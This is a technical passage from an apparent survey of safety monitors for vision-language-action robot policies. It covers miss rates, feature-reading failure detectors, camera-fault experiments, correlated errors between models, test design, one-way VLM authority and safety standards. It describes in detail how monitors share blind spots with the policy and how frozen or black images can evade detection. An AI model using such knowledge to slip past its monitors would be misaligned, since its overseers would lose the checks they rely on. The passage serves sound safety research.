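The last factor is the conditional miss rate, the share of the policy's own failures that the monitor misses. It can differ from the miss rate on a general test set. Suppose the policy fails on 1 percent of tasks and the monitor misses 10 percent of the failures in a general test. If their errors are independent, 0.1 percent of tasks end in an uncaught failure. If the monitor instead misses 50 percent of the policy's own failures, 0.5 percent of tasks do.

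One monitor can have both miss rates, even if it shares no parts with the policy. Suppose 5 percent of scenes are dark or cluttered, and the policy fails in 10 percent of these and 0.5 percent of the rest. The hard scenes then cause about half of its failures. If the monitor misses 94 percent of failures in hard scenes and 6 percent elsewhere, it misses about 10 percent of failures staged evenly across all scenes but 50 percent of those the policy produces. Catching every failure in the easy scenes would reduce uncaught failures only from 0.5 to 0.47 percent of tasks, while halving the misses in the hard scenes would reduce them to about 0.26 percent.

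### Four detectors that read the policy's features

A VLA policy computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called features or activations, as it turns an image into a motor command. RC-NF runs its own object tracker instead of using these numbers, but four other detectors take them as input.

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) take the features from the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts them into actions. When they plotted these features, failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region, so they trained one small network on successful and failed runs from several tasks. Each run has a single label, so every moment of a failed run counts as a failure, even those before anything went wrong.

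Park, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of label in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* but avoid this problem. They train an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one. A second training rule finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

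Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, need only successful runs. They fit a linear function that estimates from the activations of the policy π0.5 how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The alarm score compares this estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with the clock:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\bar T}\right)$$

Here $\bar T$ is the average length of a successful run. If half the usual time has passed but the activations suggest that 80 percent of the task remains, the score is 0.3.

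Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, also train without failures. They measure how far the last-layer features $f$ lie from those in the policy's training data, which have mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$d^2 = (f-m)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (f-m)$$

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features normally vary little. The policies start each plan from random noise, which also changes the features, so Seligmann and colleagues always compute the features from the same noise sample. A second check compares the overlapping parts of consecutive plans, as STAC does, but uses one plan at each decision instead of a batch. Either check can raise the alarm.

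| Detector | Trains on failed runs | Results on tasks left out of the detector's training |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Yes | AUC 0.78 on average in simulation |
| Hide-and-Seek | Yes | Balanced accuracy 71 to 89% in simulation, 91 and 97% in two sets of tasks on a real arm |
| Progress Probes | No | AUC 0.90 for whole runs in simulation, 0.81 for single moments on a real arm |
| VLA-FAIL | No | Designed for tasks on which the policy was trained |

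The rows use different measures and tests, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. In direct comparisons on held-out tasks, Hide-and-Seek beat the simpler version of SAFE in all five of Park and colleagues' settings, while Progress Probes and SAFE nearly tied on whole runs in simulation.

The tasks left out of the detectors' training were mostly familiar to the policies. Bhardwaj and colleagues had trained π0.5 on all the tasks in their test, and most of SAFE's simulated tests used policies already trained on the benchmark. The results therefore don't show how these detectors respond when the policy encounters something it has never learned to represent.

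### What sharing gains and what it can hide

The clearest benefit of sharing a model is speed. SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each decision, and VLA-FAIL adds 1 to 3 milliseconds. Park and colleagues compared their detector, which takes 1 millisecond, with a separate VLM, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, which took 2.3 seconds. Their detector also had higher balanced accuracy, 84 percent compared with 71 percent. But the VLM had not been trained on the policy's failures, and flagging a single frame counted as an alarm for the whole run, which probably caused many false alarms.

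The policy's features may also contain information that a general VLM lacks. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to π0.5 and to PaliGemma, the VLM that π0.5 is built on. The probe had an AUC of 0.93 on π0.5 and 0.88 on PaliGemma, so learning to control a robot seems to have added some information about when control is failing.

A monitor that uses the policy's features has the same disadvantage as a latent safety filter, which can't react to a danger that the latent state leaves out. If a policy's features are the same for an empty mug and for a mug with a metal spoon in it, the policy will put either one in the microwave, and no detector trained on those features can distinguish them. The language-conditioned filter of Tabbara and colleagues, which uses π0.5's VLM, would have the same problem if π0.5 were also the policy it guarded.

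Sometimes the features contain information about the hazard, but the policy ignores it. A probe trained to find that hazard could catch it, but the four detectors learn from task success or the policy's training data, not from examples of danger. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the policy's features and plans may look normal.

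A low score from one detector doesn't prove that the policy's activations lack the information. On a real arm pouring coffee beans, Progress Probes had an AUC of 0.26. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the activations may hardly change when a few beans spill by chance. But another detector, logpZO, scored 0.74 from the same policy's activations, and their own probe scored 0.84 when they trained it without the bean task. With 20 runs per task, these scores can vary widely.

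### Black and frozen cameras

A separate model can't help if it receives the same bad picture. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two policies, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, after a fault in one of two cameras. The scene camera showed the whole workspace, and the wrist camera moved with the arm. The faulty camera either sent black images or kept repeating its last good image. The other camera kept working, and the policy still received readings of the arm's position.

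The table shows the results for π0.5 in simulation when the fault began at the start of the run. Each row covers 150 runs.

| Camera fault | Task success | Moved another object by over 2 cm | Sustained force above 100 newtons | Exceeded a joint speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene camera black | 23% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 3% | 39% | 37% | 85% |
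| Wrist camera black | 21% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 43% | 36% | 38% |

A frozen image did more harm than a black one, but the harm took time to appear. When the wrist camera froze, the arm's movement commands during the first second pointed in almost exactly the same direction as with live images. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, they were almost unrelated to the normal commands.

Suh and colleagues also ran ten trials per condition on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded every time with working cameras, nine times with a black scene camera and five times with a frozen one. It never succeeded with either wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the arm touched something it shouldn't have. A detector trained on task outcomes would be trained to treat such runs as normal.

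These experiments measured the policies. What a monitor on the same camera would do has to be inferred from its design:

- **A black image** should be easy to detect, because it resembles nothing in a store of ordinary images. The risk is a VLM that answers "no hazard" because none is visible. Its prompt needs a "cannot tell" option, which the trigger should treat as an alarm.
- **A frozen image in AESOP's fast detector** would match the stored observations as well as it did when it was new, so the score would stay low indefinitely.
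- **A frozen image in a VLM** would produce new verdicts about an old scene. A person who arrived after the freeze would be in none of them. A VLM that receives video and the elapsed time, as in Sentinel, might eventually report that the robot is stuck.
- **A frozen image in Progress Probes** could cause an alarm through the clock. If all the policy's inputs froze at the start, the estimate would stay near 1 and the score would grow as $t/\bar T$. With an illustrative threshold of 0.2 and a 15-second task, the alarm would come after 3 seconds, when the commands may already be wrong. With one camera still working, the estimate could keep falling and delay the alarm.

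*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested a probe on a policy's activations in simulation, using damaged images. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the policy's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. In the failed runs, the probe distinguished the moments just before failure from earlier ones with an AUC of 0.97. Shifting the image instead lowered the same probe's AUC to 0.69. The 0.97 is also inflated, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Even with undamaged images, the probe raised an average of 3.3 separate alarms per run.

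### Errors that coincide without shared parts

The classic experiment on this problem used ordinary software. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification for a simplified missile-defense decision. In a million tests, each program was right more than 99 percent of the time, but two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if their errors were independent. Some inputs were harder than others, and students working separately made mistakes on the same ones.

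Language models show a similar tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reported that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

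None of these three studies involved a robot, so we can only infer from them that a VLM monitor and a VLA policy will overlook the same hazards. The inference is plausible because developers build VLA policies from VLMs and train many VLMs on similar web data. The effect could be weaker in robots because a policy also learns from recorded movements, or stronger because the monitor and the policy often share a camera.

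### What each remedy separates

| Change to the monitor | Shared cause it can remove | Shared cause that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | Gaps in the features of the policy's backbone | The camera, and mistakes that most large models make |
| Another sensor | Black, frozen or blocked images | Dangers that the sensor can't register |
| Other training data | Situations missing from the policy's recordings | Situations missing from both |
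| A check without a learned model | Errors typical of learned models | Dangers for which nobody wrote a rule |

A monitor from another model family can be useful if it misses different failures, even if it doesn't miss fewer. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several monitors on 300 failed simulated runs of π0.5, with thresholds that allowed false alarms on 5 percent of successful runs. By the end of the run, Progress Probes had missed 36 percent of the failures, and the two versions of SAFE had missed 23 and 28 percent. Robometer, a separate VLM with 4 billion parameters, missed 67 percent without special training and 28 percent after training on the policy's successes and failures.

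If a robot ran Progress Probes and the trained Robometer together, both could miss anywhere from 0 to 28 percent of failures. They would both miss 10 percent if their errors were independent. For a policy that fails on 1 percent of tasks, failures would go uncaught on 0.1 percent of tasks with independent errors and on 0.28 percent in the worst case. The published results don't show which figure is closer, because they don't include the number of failures that both monitors missed. The combined false alarm rate could reach 10 percent.

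Adding another sensor is the remedy with the best support from robot experiments, although those experiments tested policies rather than monitors. Suh and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 with and without readings of the arm's position. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, the arm dropped the object in 29 percent of simulated runs without these readings and 4 percent with them. For GR00T, the figures were 43 and 7 percent. The readings helped much less when the image froze, perhaps because the policy continued to rely on the image. A monitor with its own force sensor or laser scanner wouldn't depend on the camera at all, but it couldn't read a warning sign.

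Different training data help only with the faults they contain, as the drop from 0.97 to 0.69 in Mahato and Ren's test suggests. Suh and colleagues also trained policies with blacked-out cameras. Task success improved in some conditions, but in others the arm touched or moved surrounding objects more often.

A few lines of code can catch both camera faults without a learned model. A brightness test detects a black image, and comparing consecutive images detects a freeze, since sensor noise normally makes two live images differ slightly. Timestamps help only if the camera sets them, because software that stamps images on arrival will give an old image a new timestamp. A joint speed limit is a weaker backup. In the table above, it would have flagged 85 percent of the runs with a frozen scene camera and 38 percent of those with a frozen wrist camera, but none with a black image. It might also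 have flagged those runs only after the arm had hit something.

These checks need so little computation that they can run before every verdict. If one fails, the system should discard the VLM's answer and start a fallback that doesn't need the faulty camera. The checks can't detect the spoon in the mug, because the image is perfect and the models miss the danger. For that, a robot needs a second model trained separately to recognize such dangers, or a rule against starting the microwave until a metal detector has checked the contents.

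### Conditional miss rates on real robots

Researchers have measured conditional miss rates on real robots, but only in small laboratory tests. In one, Sentinel caught all ten failures of a chair-pushing robot. With so few failures, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence.

Park and colleagues' results on the real arm put a rough upper limit on the share of failures their detector missed. Its balanced accuracy was 97 percent, so it missed at most 6 percent of the failures, and that many only if it raised no false alarms. On their other set of left-out tasks it scored 91 percent, so it could have missed up to 17 percent. Both limits apply to the policy's own failures to complete a task while the cameras were working, not to harm.

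A direct test of the effect of sharing would run an internal detector and a separate one on the same robot, include camera faults and unfamiliar hazards, and count the failures missed by each detector and by both. No such test appears to have been published. It would also take a long time with a good policy. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 10 percent of policy failures requires 29 failures, even if the monitor catches them all. A policy that fails on 1 percent of tasks needs about 2,900 tasks to produce 29 failures.

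## Testing a monitor without real accidents

Some hazards, such as a fire on a landing pad, are too rare for developers to wait for and too dangerous to cause on purpose, so researchers place odd objects in a simulator, corrupt recorded demonstrations, stage harmless props in front of a real robot, or generate images and video. Each method can make a monitor look better or worse than it is.

### Objects placed in a simulator

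To test their 2023 monitor, Elhafsi and colleagues built driving scenes by hand in the CARLA simulator. In 16 scenes they put a billboard or poster showing a stop sign along the route, and in 18 a truck carrying a traffic light. In 15 more, an airplane, boat, elephant, robot or train appeared in the next lane. Another 20 scenes had only working stop signs and traffic lights. The test car obeyed any stop sign or light that its object detector found. Elhafsi and colleagues report that all the edge cases made it stop somewhere unsafe, such as in an intersection or on a freeway, so those scenes were hazardous for this car as well as unusual.

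Each stretch of a drive was labeled by whether the placed object was in view. These labels are easy to produce, but they don't mark the last moment the car could avoid harm, so they can't be used to measure lead time.

The simulator's graphics made some of the hazards easier to detect. The strange objects, including an elephant, looked like cartoons beside the more realistic scenery. A conventional detector that only measures how unusual an image looks caught 67 percent of them, but just 31 percent of the false stop signs. It could flag the elephant without any information about what belongs on a road. Another conventional detector, which looks for mistakes by the car's vision system, caught 63 percent of the traffic lights on trucks and only 7 percent of the strange objects. The vision system often failed to recognize the truck itself, a Tesla Cybertruck, so some of the truck alarms may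 have had nothing to do with the traffic lights. Adding the same truck without traffic lights to the ordinary scenes would show how many.

The measured false-alarm rate also depends on which ordinary scenes the researchers include. The language model raised false alarms on 9 percent of observations in the ordinary stop-sign scenes and 46 percent in the ordinary traffic-light scenes, so a different mix of the two would have changed its overall rate of 22 percent.

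### Perturbed demonstrations

Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, wrote a program called FailGen that turns successful robot-arm demonstrations into failures. It works in RLBench, a collection of simulated tasks that stores each demonstration as keyframes, the main poses the arm passes through. FailGen can make seven kinds of change:

- leave the gripper open when it should close
- loosen the grip while the arm carries the object
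- shift a keyframe to the wrong position
- turn the gripper to the wrong angle
- leave out a necessary rotation
- perform the steps in the wrong order, such as moving a cube toward a drawer before opening it
- use the wrong object

FailGen tries each change at every keyframe and uses the simulator's success check to find which changes make the task fail. Text templates then supply the explanation, for example that the gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle, so nobody has to label individual images. Duan and colleagues used this method to produce 49,000 pairs of images and questions from 79 tasks. They trained AHA on these pairs, a VLM that judges whether a step succeeded and explains any failure.

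AHA correctly judged success or failure in all 130 cases that FailGen made in a different simulator, but in only 64 percent of cases from a real robot. GPT-4o, with five worked examples in its prompt, scored 97 percent on the 130 simulated cases, so those failures were probably too obvious to make a useful test.

The study's three test sets may also have contained far more failures than successes. One untrained VLM scored below 2 percent on all three, although always giving the same answer would score 50 percent on an even mix. Either the VLM rarely gave a usable answer or nearly all the cases were failures. If nearly all were failures, a program that always answered "failed" would have scored close to 100 percent.

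Pacaud and colleagues, who also generate failures by altering successful runs, checked how realistic their failures were. They ran a robot policy on 92 simulated tasks, labeled three of its failures per task by hand, and found a mix of failure types similar to that in their generated set. Even so, training a VLM only on simulated failures lowered its accuracy on one set of real recordings from 75 to 66 percent, while raising it in the simulator from 65 to 82 percent. When they added failures made from real recordings, accuracy on the real set rose to 85 percent. They made most of these added failures by changing the instruction so that it no longer matched a correct movement. They considered editing the images instead but judged current editing models physically unreliable.

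A generator also produces only the faults on its list. For example, none of FailGen's seven changes puts a metal spoon in a mug that is about to go into a microwave.

### Props in front of a real robot

Pacaud and colleagues also disturbed a real UR5 arm while it put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. During half of the runs, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one. The experimenters knew what they had changed, and they judged each run by whether the arm completed the task. People also labeled every step as a success or a failure in a separate set of recordings from the same type of arm.

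Real props avoid rendering artifacts, but they can leave other clues. If a hand reaches into the picture before every staged problem, a monitor can learn to react to the hand. The props must also be harmless. In the AESOP flights, the hazard on the drone's landing box was another drone rather than a fire, so those flights can't show whether the system would recognize real smoke. Staged tests are also usually small because someone has to reset the scene after every run.

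### Generated images and video

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested whether models choose a suitable response to a hazard, using images from generated video. They made the test as follows:

1. GPT-5.6 combined a type of robot, a setting, a risk and a correct response into a written scenario with draft labels.
2. A video generator, Seedance 2.5, produced the scene.
3. GPT-5.6 selected frames and rejected those in which important objects were blurred or hidden.
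4. Five experts and GPT-6 Astra checked the labels separately. The experts then settled every disagreement, and every label that both had judged wrong.

The third step removes hard-to-see hazards, which a robot's camera will encounter. Indukuri and colleagues similarly dropped generated images whose labels they could not agree on.

The wording of a task can also reveal the answer. For instance, a model can recognize a request to do something harmful without seeing the scene. GPT-5.6 Sol got 50 percent of the single-image decisions completely right with the image and 32 percent without it. Running a benchmark without its images is an easy way to measure how much of the score depends on vision.

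Generated scenes can be physically wrong too. *ICAT* (2026) bases its hazards on incident reports and safety manuals, because a language model that invents them freely may get the cause of an accident wrong. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) takes the arm's motion from a recording of a real failure, such as a dropped reel of parts, and transfers it into a recording of a successful run. A world model then generates video of what would follow. The same motion may lead to a different result in the new scene, so vision models and human reviewers label what the video shows, not what the researchers intended. Six of the 75 failure clips used for training showed a different failure from the intended one. Reviewers also discarded about 10 percent of all generated material. Santhosh and colleagues used the clips only for training and tested the detector on real recordings, so artifacts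 in the generated video could not inflate its score.

### How many alarms are real

Indukuri and colleagues balanced their test so that half of the images showed a hazard. Their best model found 88 percent of the hazards, with false alarms on 19 percent of the harmless images. If $\pi$ is the share of images with a hazard, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

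$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this formula to 10,000 images, first with the share of hazards in the test and then with a share closer to what a working robot might meet.

| | Hazards in 50% of images | Hazards in 0.1% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a hazard | 5,000 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 4,400 | 8.8 |
| False alarms | 950 | 1,898 |
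| Share of alarms that are real | 82% | 0.46% |

At the lower prevalence, the share of the same monitor's alarms that are real falls from four in five to about one in 217. For half of them to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 19 percent to about 0.09 percent.

The calculation assumes that $d$ and $f$ stay the same in service. Half of the harmless images in this test were deliberately strange, so false alarms on routine scenes may be rarer. To check, developers can measure the detection rate on a collection of hazards and the false-alarm rate on long recordings of ordinary work, then combine the two with an estimate of how common hazards are.

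### How many hazards a test needs

Suppose a monitor misses a share $p$ of all hazards. The probability that it catches $n$ independent hazards in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect test, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 0.1 percent of hazards, engineers must test it on about 3,000 independent hazards without a miss. That number is 3 divided by 0.001, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the monitor misses one hazard, they need about 4,700. When Elhafsi and colleagues gave their monitor correct scene descriptions, it caught all 50 anomalies, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 6 percent.

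The same bound applies to false alarms. In a real test session, Santhosh and colleagues' detector caught 33 of 36 failures and raised no alarm in 41 episodes without a failure. The true miss rate could still be as high as 20 percent, and the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 7 percent. Failures occurred in 33 of the 74 episodes, far more often than in a working factory. If one episode in 1,000 contained a failure, a 7 percent false alarm rate would mean about 70 false alarms per failure.

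A 100-second video of a burning roof at 30 frames per second has 3,000 frames, but it contains one fire. The monitor's results on those frames are not independent, because its mistakes tend to last for many frames. Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$ between results from the same video, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. For $m$ videos of $k$ frames each, the number of independent trials that carry about as much information is

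$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Ten videos of 300 frames with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 11 independent trials, not 3,000.

Large benchmarks can also have less variety than their size suggests. Cui and colleagues' 1,092 single-image tasks use only 351 images, most of them paired with several instructions. AHA's main test set has 11,000 image-question pairs, but they come from ten tasks. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) describes how a simulator can produce thousands of labeled variations of one hazard by changing the lighting, the viewpoint or a person's pose. These variations can show which conditions cause a monitor to miss the hazard, but they all share that one hazard and one set of graphics.

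Even a test with 3,000 independent hazards bounds the miss rate only for the kind of hazards tested. If one generator made them all, the bound may not hold for hazards on a real street.

### From detector scores to outcomes

A detector score comes from running the monitor on fixed images or recordings and comparing its answers with labels. In a closed-loop test, the alarm changes what the robot does and therefore what happens next. Pacaud and colleagues tested their monitor, Guardian, in a closed loop on the real arm. After an alarm, the system passed the monitor's explanation to the planner and tried again, up to three times. The table adds up the results of the three tasks.

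| Monitor | Normal runs completed (of 60) | Disturbed runs completed (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| VLM without failure training | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian, the same VLM after training | 44 | 38 |

The untrained VLM had judged 73 percent of cases correctly on a balanced set of recordings from the same type of arm. That score did not show that it would rescue many disturbed runs but cause some normal ones to fail. At these rates, it would increase the number of completed tasks only if people disturbed more than 27 percent of runs. With so few runs, the drop from 34 to 28 could also be chance.

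Task completion is only part of what matters for safety. A closed-loop test of a monitor and its fallback should report four results:

- The lead time, counted from the moment the alarm reaches the controller.
- The harm avoided, found by running the same hazards with the monitor on and off.
- The number of needless fallbacks per hour of ordinary operation.
- The harm that the fallback itself causes, both after correct alarms and after false ones.

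*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines timing most closely. Each of its 438 generated and simulated household videos is labeled with four times: when the danger first becomes visible, the deadline for intervening, the point of no return and the impact. Two people labeled every video, and 238 videos needed another round because the first labels differed too much. One model flagged a hazard in 97 percent of the videos, but its warning came between the first visible sign and the deadline in only 22 percent. In more than half of the videos, it came before there was any sign of danger.

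The deadline is only 0.2 seconds before the point of no return, and Pu and colleagues' own monitor, HD-Guard, took an average of 3.1 seconds to respond. The benchmark scores the time a model gives for the hazard, not the time its answer arrives, so a warning in the best category could reach a real robot too late.

| Benchmark or test | Lead time | Harm avoided | Needless fallbacks | Harm from the fallback |
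|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Timing within the video, without the response time | No | No, since every video contains a hazard | No |
| Cui and colleagues | No | No | Share of safe tasks that a model restricts | No, though a judge checks the proposed action |
| Pacaud and colleagues | No | Only as extra tasks completed | Only through their effect on normal runs | Not separately |

Needless fallbacks should be reported separately, because they can increase even as a monitor's overall score improves. When Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 generated examples, its overall score on image sequences rose from 13 to 27 percent, but the share of safe tasks that it restricted also rose, from 47 to 72 percent. They leave closed-loop tests to future work.

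The last column has the fewest entries, but engineers could fill much of it in simulation without endangering anyone. They could trigger the fallback at random moments in runs with no hazard present and count the collisions, dropped objects and blocked paths that follow. This test doesn't need a VLM, so they could run it thousands of times before choosing one.

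## What can be proved and certified

Tests can estimate how often a monitor or a fallback fails. A proof covers every run that meets its conditions, but none of the systems described so far has a proof for the whole way from a semantic hazard to safety. For a robot to escape a hazard, five things have to go right:

1. The monitor detects the hazard.
2. The alarm and any verdict arrive in time.
3. The system chooses a suitable fallback.
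4. The robot can still reach that fallback.
5. The fallback is safe when the robot gets there.

The robot escapes only if all five steps succeed, so its probability of escaping is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If each of these is 95 percent, the robot escapes 77 percent of the time. A proof can raise one of the five to 100 percent while the proof's conditions hold, but it doesn't change the others. In the San Francisco incidents, Cruise's car failed at the third step because it pulled over when it should have stayed still. Waymo's cars failed at the second because the operators answered too late.

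In the table, "proved" means a link follows mathematically from stated conditions, "measured" means an experiment tested it, and "assumed" means the design or test took it for granted.

| System | Hazard detected | In time | Right fallback chosen | Fallback reachable | Safe on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with reachability analysis | Proved, for limits on the robot's state | Proved | Assumed (there is only one) | Proved | Proved, for the same limits |
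| AESOP | Measured | Assumed (about 5% of test answers were late) | Measured only for whether to fall back | Proved | Assumed, beyond the stated limits |
| FORTRESS | Assumed | Measured from the alarm onward | Measured | Measured in simulation | Measured in simulation |
| Semantic Lookout | Assumed in the harbor runs | Measured, for a vessel at rest | Measured | Assumed from one image | Assumed until a person takes over |
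| Sentinel | Measured | Measured | Assumed (stop the arm) | Assumed | Assumed |
| RC-NF | Measured | Measured | Demonstrated, without a success rate | Demonstrated | Assumed |
| ReAP | Measured | Measured in simulation | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Only the first row of the table has proofs for both detection and fallback, and they cover only hazards that an engineer has written down as limits on the robot's state. AESOP's theorem covers just one step between detection and fallback, and Sinha and colleagues leave guarantees about the detector's error rates to future work.

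Latent safety filters are missing from the table because their experiments measured the links together. For example, Nakamura and colleagues counted the runs that still ended in a spill, but the totals don't show which link failed.

### One-way authority

A VLM can influence a robot's safety without weakening anything engineers have proved, provided that it can only add interventions, such as a stop or a detour, and can never overrule a verified check. If a laser scanner detects something 40 centimeters ahead and the VLM classifies it as a shadow, the robot still stops.

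Let $x$ be the robot's state and $f(x,u)$ the state that a command $u$ leads to. Let $S$ be the set of states from which a verified fallback controller can keep the robot within its stated limits indefinitely. At every step, the robot carries out

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{task}} & \text{if } f(x,u_{\text{task}}) \in S \text{ and the VLM has raised no alarm} \\ u_{\text{fallback}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

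The check lets the task command through only if it leads to a state in $S$. The fallback command also keeps the robot in $S$, because $S$ is the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the robot within its limits. A robot that starts in $S$ therefore remains there after every step. The VLM affects only which of two acceptable commands the robot carries out. If avoiding collisions is one of the stated limits, it is guaranteed even when the VLM's verdict is wrong, unreadable or missing.

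AlphaAdj follows the same principle, since its VLM can only add caution.

The argument requires, among other conditions, that the fallback work from every state in which a switch can happen. A classical decision module usually starts the fallback near the edge of $S$, whereas a VLM may raise an alarm anywhere, for example while an arm is carrying a full pan past someone. If there are several fallbacks, each works from its own set of starting states, and the verified check must reject the VLM's choice if the robot's current state is outside that fallback's set.

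Rapid switching can do harm even when each switch is acceptable. Suppose a drone flying at 2 meters per second is halfway between two landing sites, each 20 meters away. If the VLM changes its choice every 5 seconds, the drone flies 10 meters toward one site, turns back, and never reaches either. If the state includes battery charge, the proof covers this case, because $S$ then contains only states with enough charge to land and the check forces a landing in time. Otherwise, the drone can obey every stated limit until its battery runs out and it falls. Repeated braking can also make a tall load sway, which is not captured by modeling the robot as one rigid body. AESOP avoids turning back and forth between sites by following the chosen recovery trajectory to its end.

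A VLM can also impose a restriction that the robot is already violating. For example, suppose a robot is half a meter farther from an obstacle than the minimum distance and is closing at 0.5 meters per second. With AlphaAdj's $\alpha$ at 2 per second, it may close at up to 1 meter per second. If the VLM lowers $\alpha$ to 0.5, the limit drops to 0.25 meters per second, and the robot needs time to brake. The controller therefore has to obey the verified limit at all times and meet the VLM's stricter limit as soon as it can. Similarly, if a VLM marks both the road ahead and the shoulder as forbidden, the car still must not hit the truck beside it.

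One-way authority can leave a robot stopped unnecessarily. A laser scanner may stop the robot for steam or tall grass, and the VLM can't release the robot even if it recognizes the steam. Engineers will want to let the VLM cancel such stops, but then a single VLM error could cause a collision.

The proof does not cover semantic hazards because $S$ depends on a list of limits, and the fire on the landing pad is on that list only if a correct verdict adds it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* identifies certified robustness over a robot's whole trajectory as one of the field's open problems.

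### Two good stages and a 15 percent miss rate

AESOP's fast detector and slow reasoner run in series, so a hazard gets through if either stage misses it. Suppose the detector catches 95 percent of hazards and the reasoner recognizes 89 percent of them. If their errors are independent, the share of hazards they miss is

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.89 = 0.1545$$

or about 15 percent. Sinha and colleagues measured both rates, but with different test material, so the product is an illustration and not a result for AESOP.

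Correlated errors matter little in this arrangement. The combined miss rate is 11 percent if the two stages always miss the same hazards and 16 percent if they never do. Late verdicts matter more. If 5 percent of verdicts arrive after the deadline and there is no default fallback, the robot fails to respond in time to about 20 percent of hazards.

The stages could also run side by side, with either one able to trigger the fallback. They would then miss 0.55 percent of hazards if their errors were independent, and at most 5 percent if they were not. But the slow reasoner would have to examine every scene, and it could no longer filter out the fast detector's false alarms.

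IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, the lowest level requires an average probability of dangerous failure below 10 percent each time the function is needed. The illustrated monitor's failure probability is about 1.5 times that limit. To get below 10 percent, the reasoner would have to recognize about 95 percent of hazards instead of 89.

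This comparison isn't a test of compliance with IEC 61508. The standard's failure probabilities mainly describe hardware that breaks at random, such as a relay that sticks. A VLM that mistakes a diver's flag for a buoy isn't broken, and it will probably repeat the mistake. IEC 61508 addresses such systematic errors by regulating how engineers specify, build and test the system, and a low miss rate can't replace that work. A robot that meets hazards every week would also fall under a different scale, measured in dangerous failures per hour.

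### Standards for robots, aircraft and AI

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and the installations around them, and ISO published new editions of both its parts in 2025. Safety functions such as a protective stop must reach a stated reliability, which ISO 13849 grades from a to e by the rate of dangerous failures per hour. A VLM can request a stop like any ordinary controller, but the VLM is much harder to grade because the grades suit components with known failure rates and software from a controlled development process.

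ASTM F3269, a standard practice for run-time assurance, is the closest match to the architecture described above. It uses a trusted monitor and trusted recovery functions to bound the behavior of a complex function that engineers can't fully verify. ASTM published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened it to aircraft in general in 2021. A VLM could easily serve as the complex function, but a VLM used as the trusted monitor would need the same assurance that the practice is meant to make unnecessary for complex software.

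The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) makes a similar distinction between AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. A robot with one-way authority belongs to the second group as long as nobody relies on the VLM for safety. It moves into the first group if the manufacturer claims a lower risk because of the VLM.

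The report offers guidance but sets no criteria for passing. A more detailed specification, TS 22440, is in preparation. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, the second part of TS 22440 will cover architectures for both arrangements. The third part contains worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on April 11, 2026.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027. It excludes transport by air and water and most type-approved road vehicles, so delivery drones, robotaxis and vessels like milliAmpère fall under other rules, such as aviation law for drones or the IMO code for cargo ships. The regulation covers warehouse robots and robot arms but exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, including most of the robots in the experiments.

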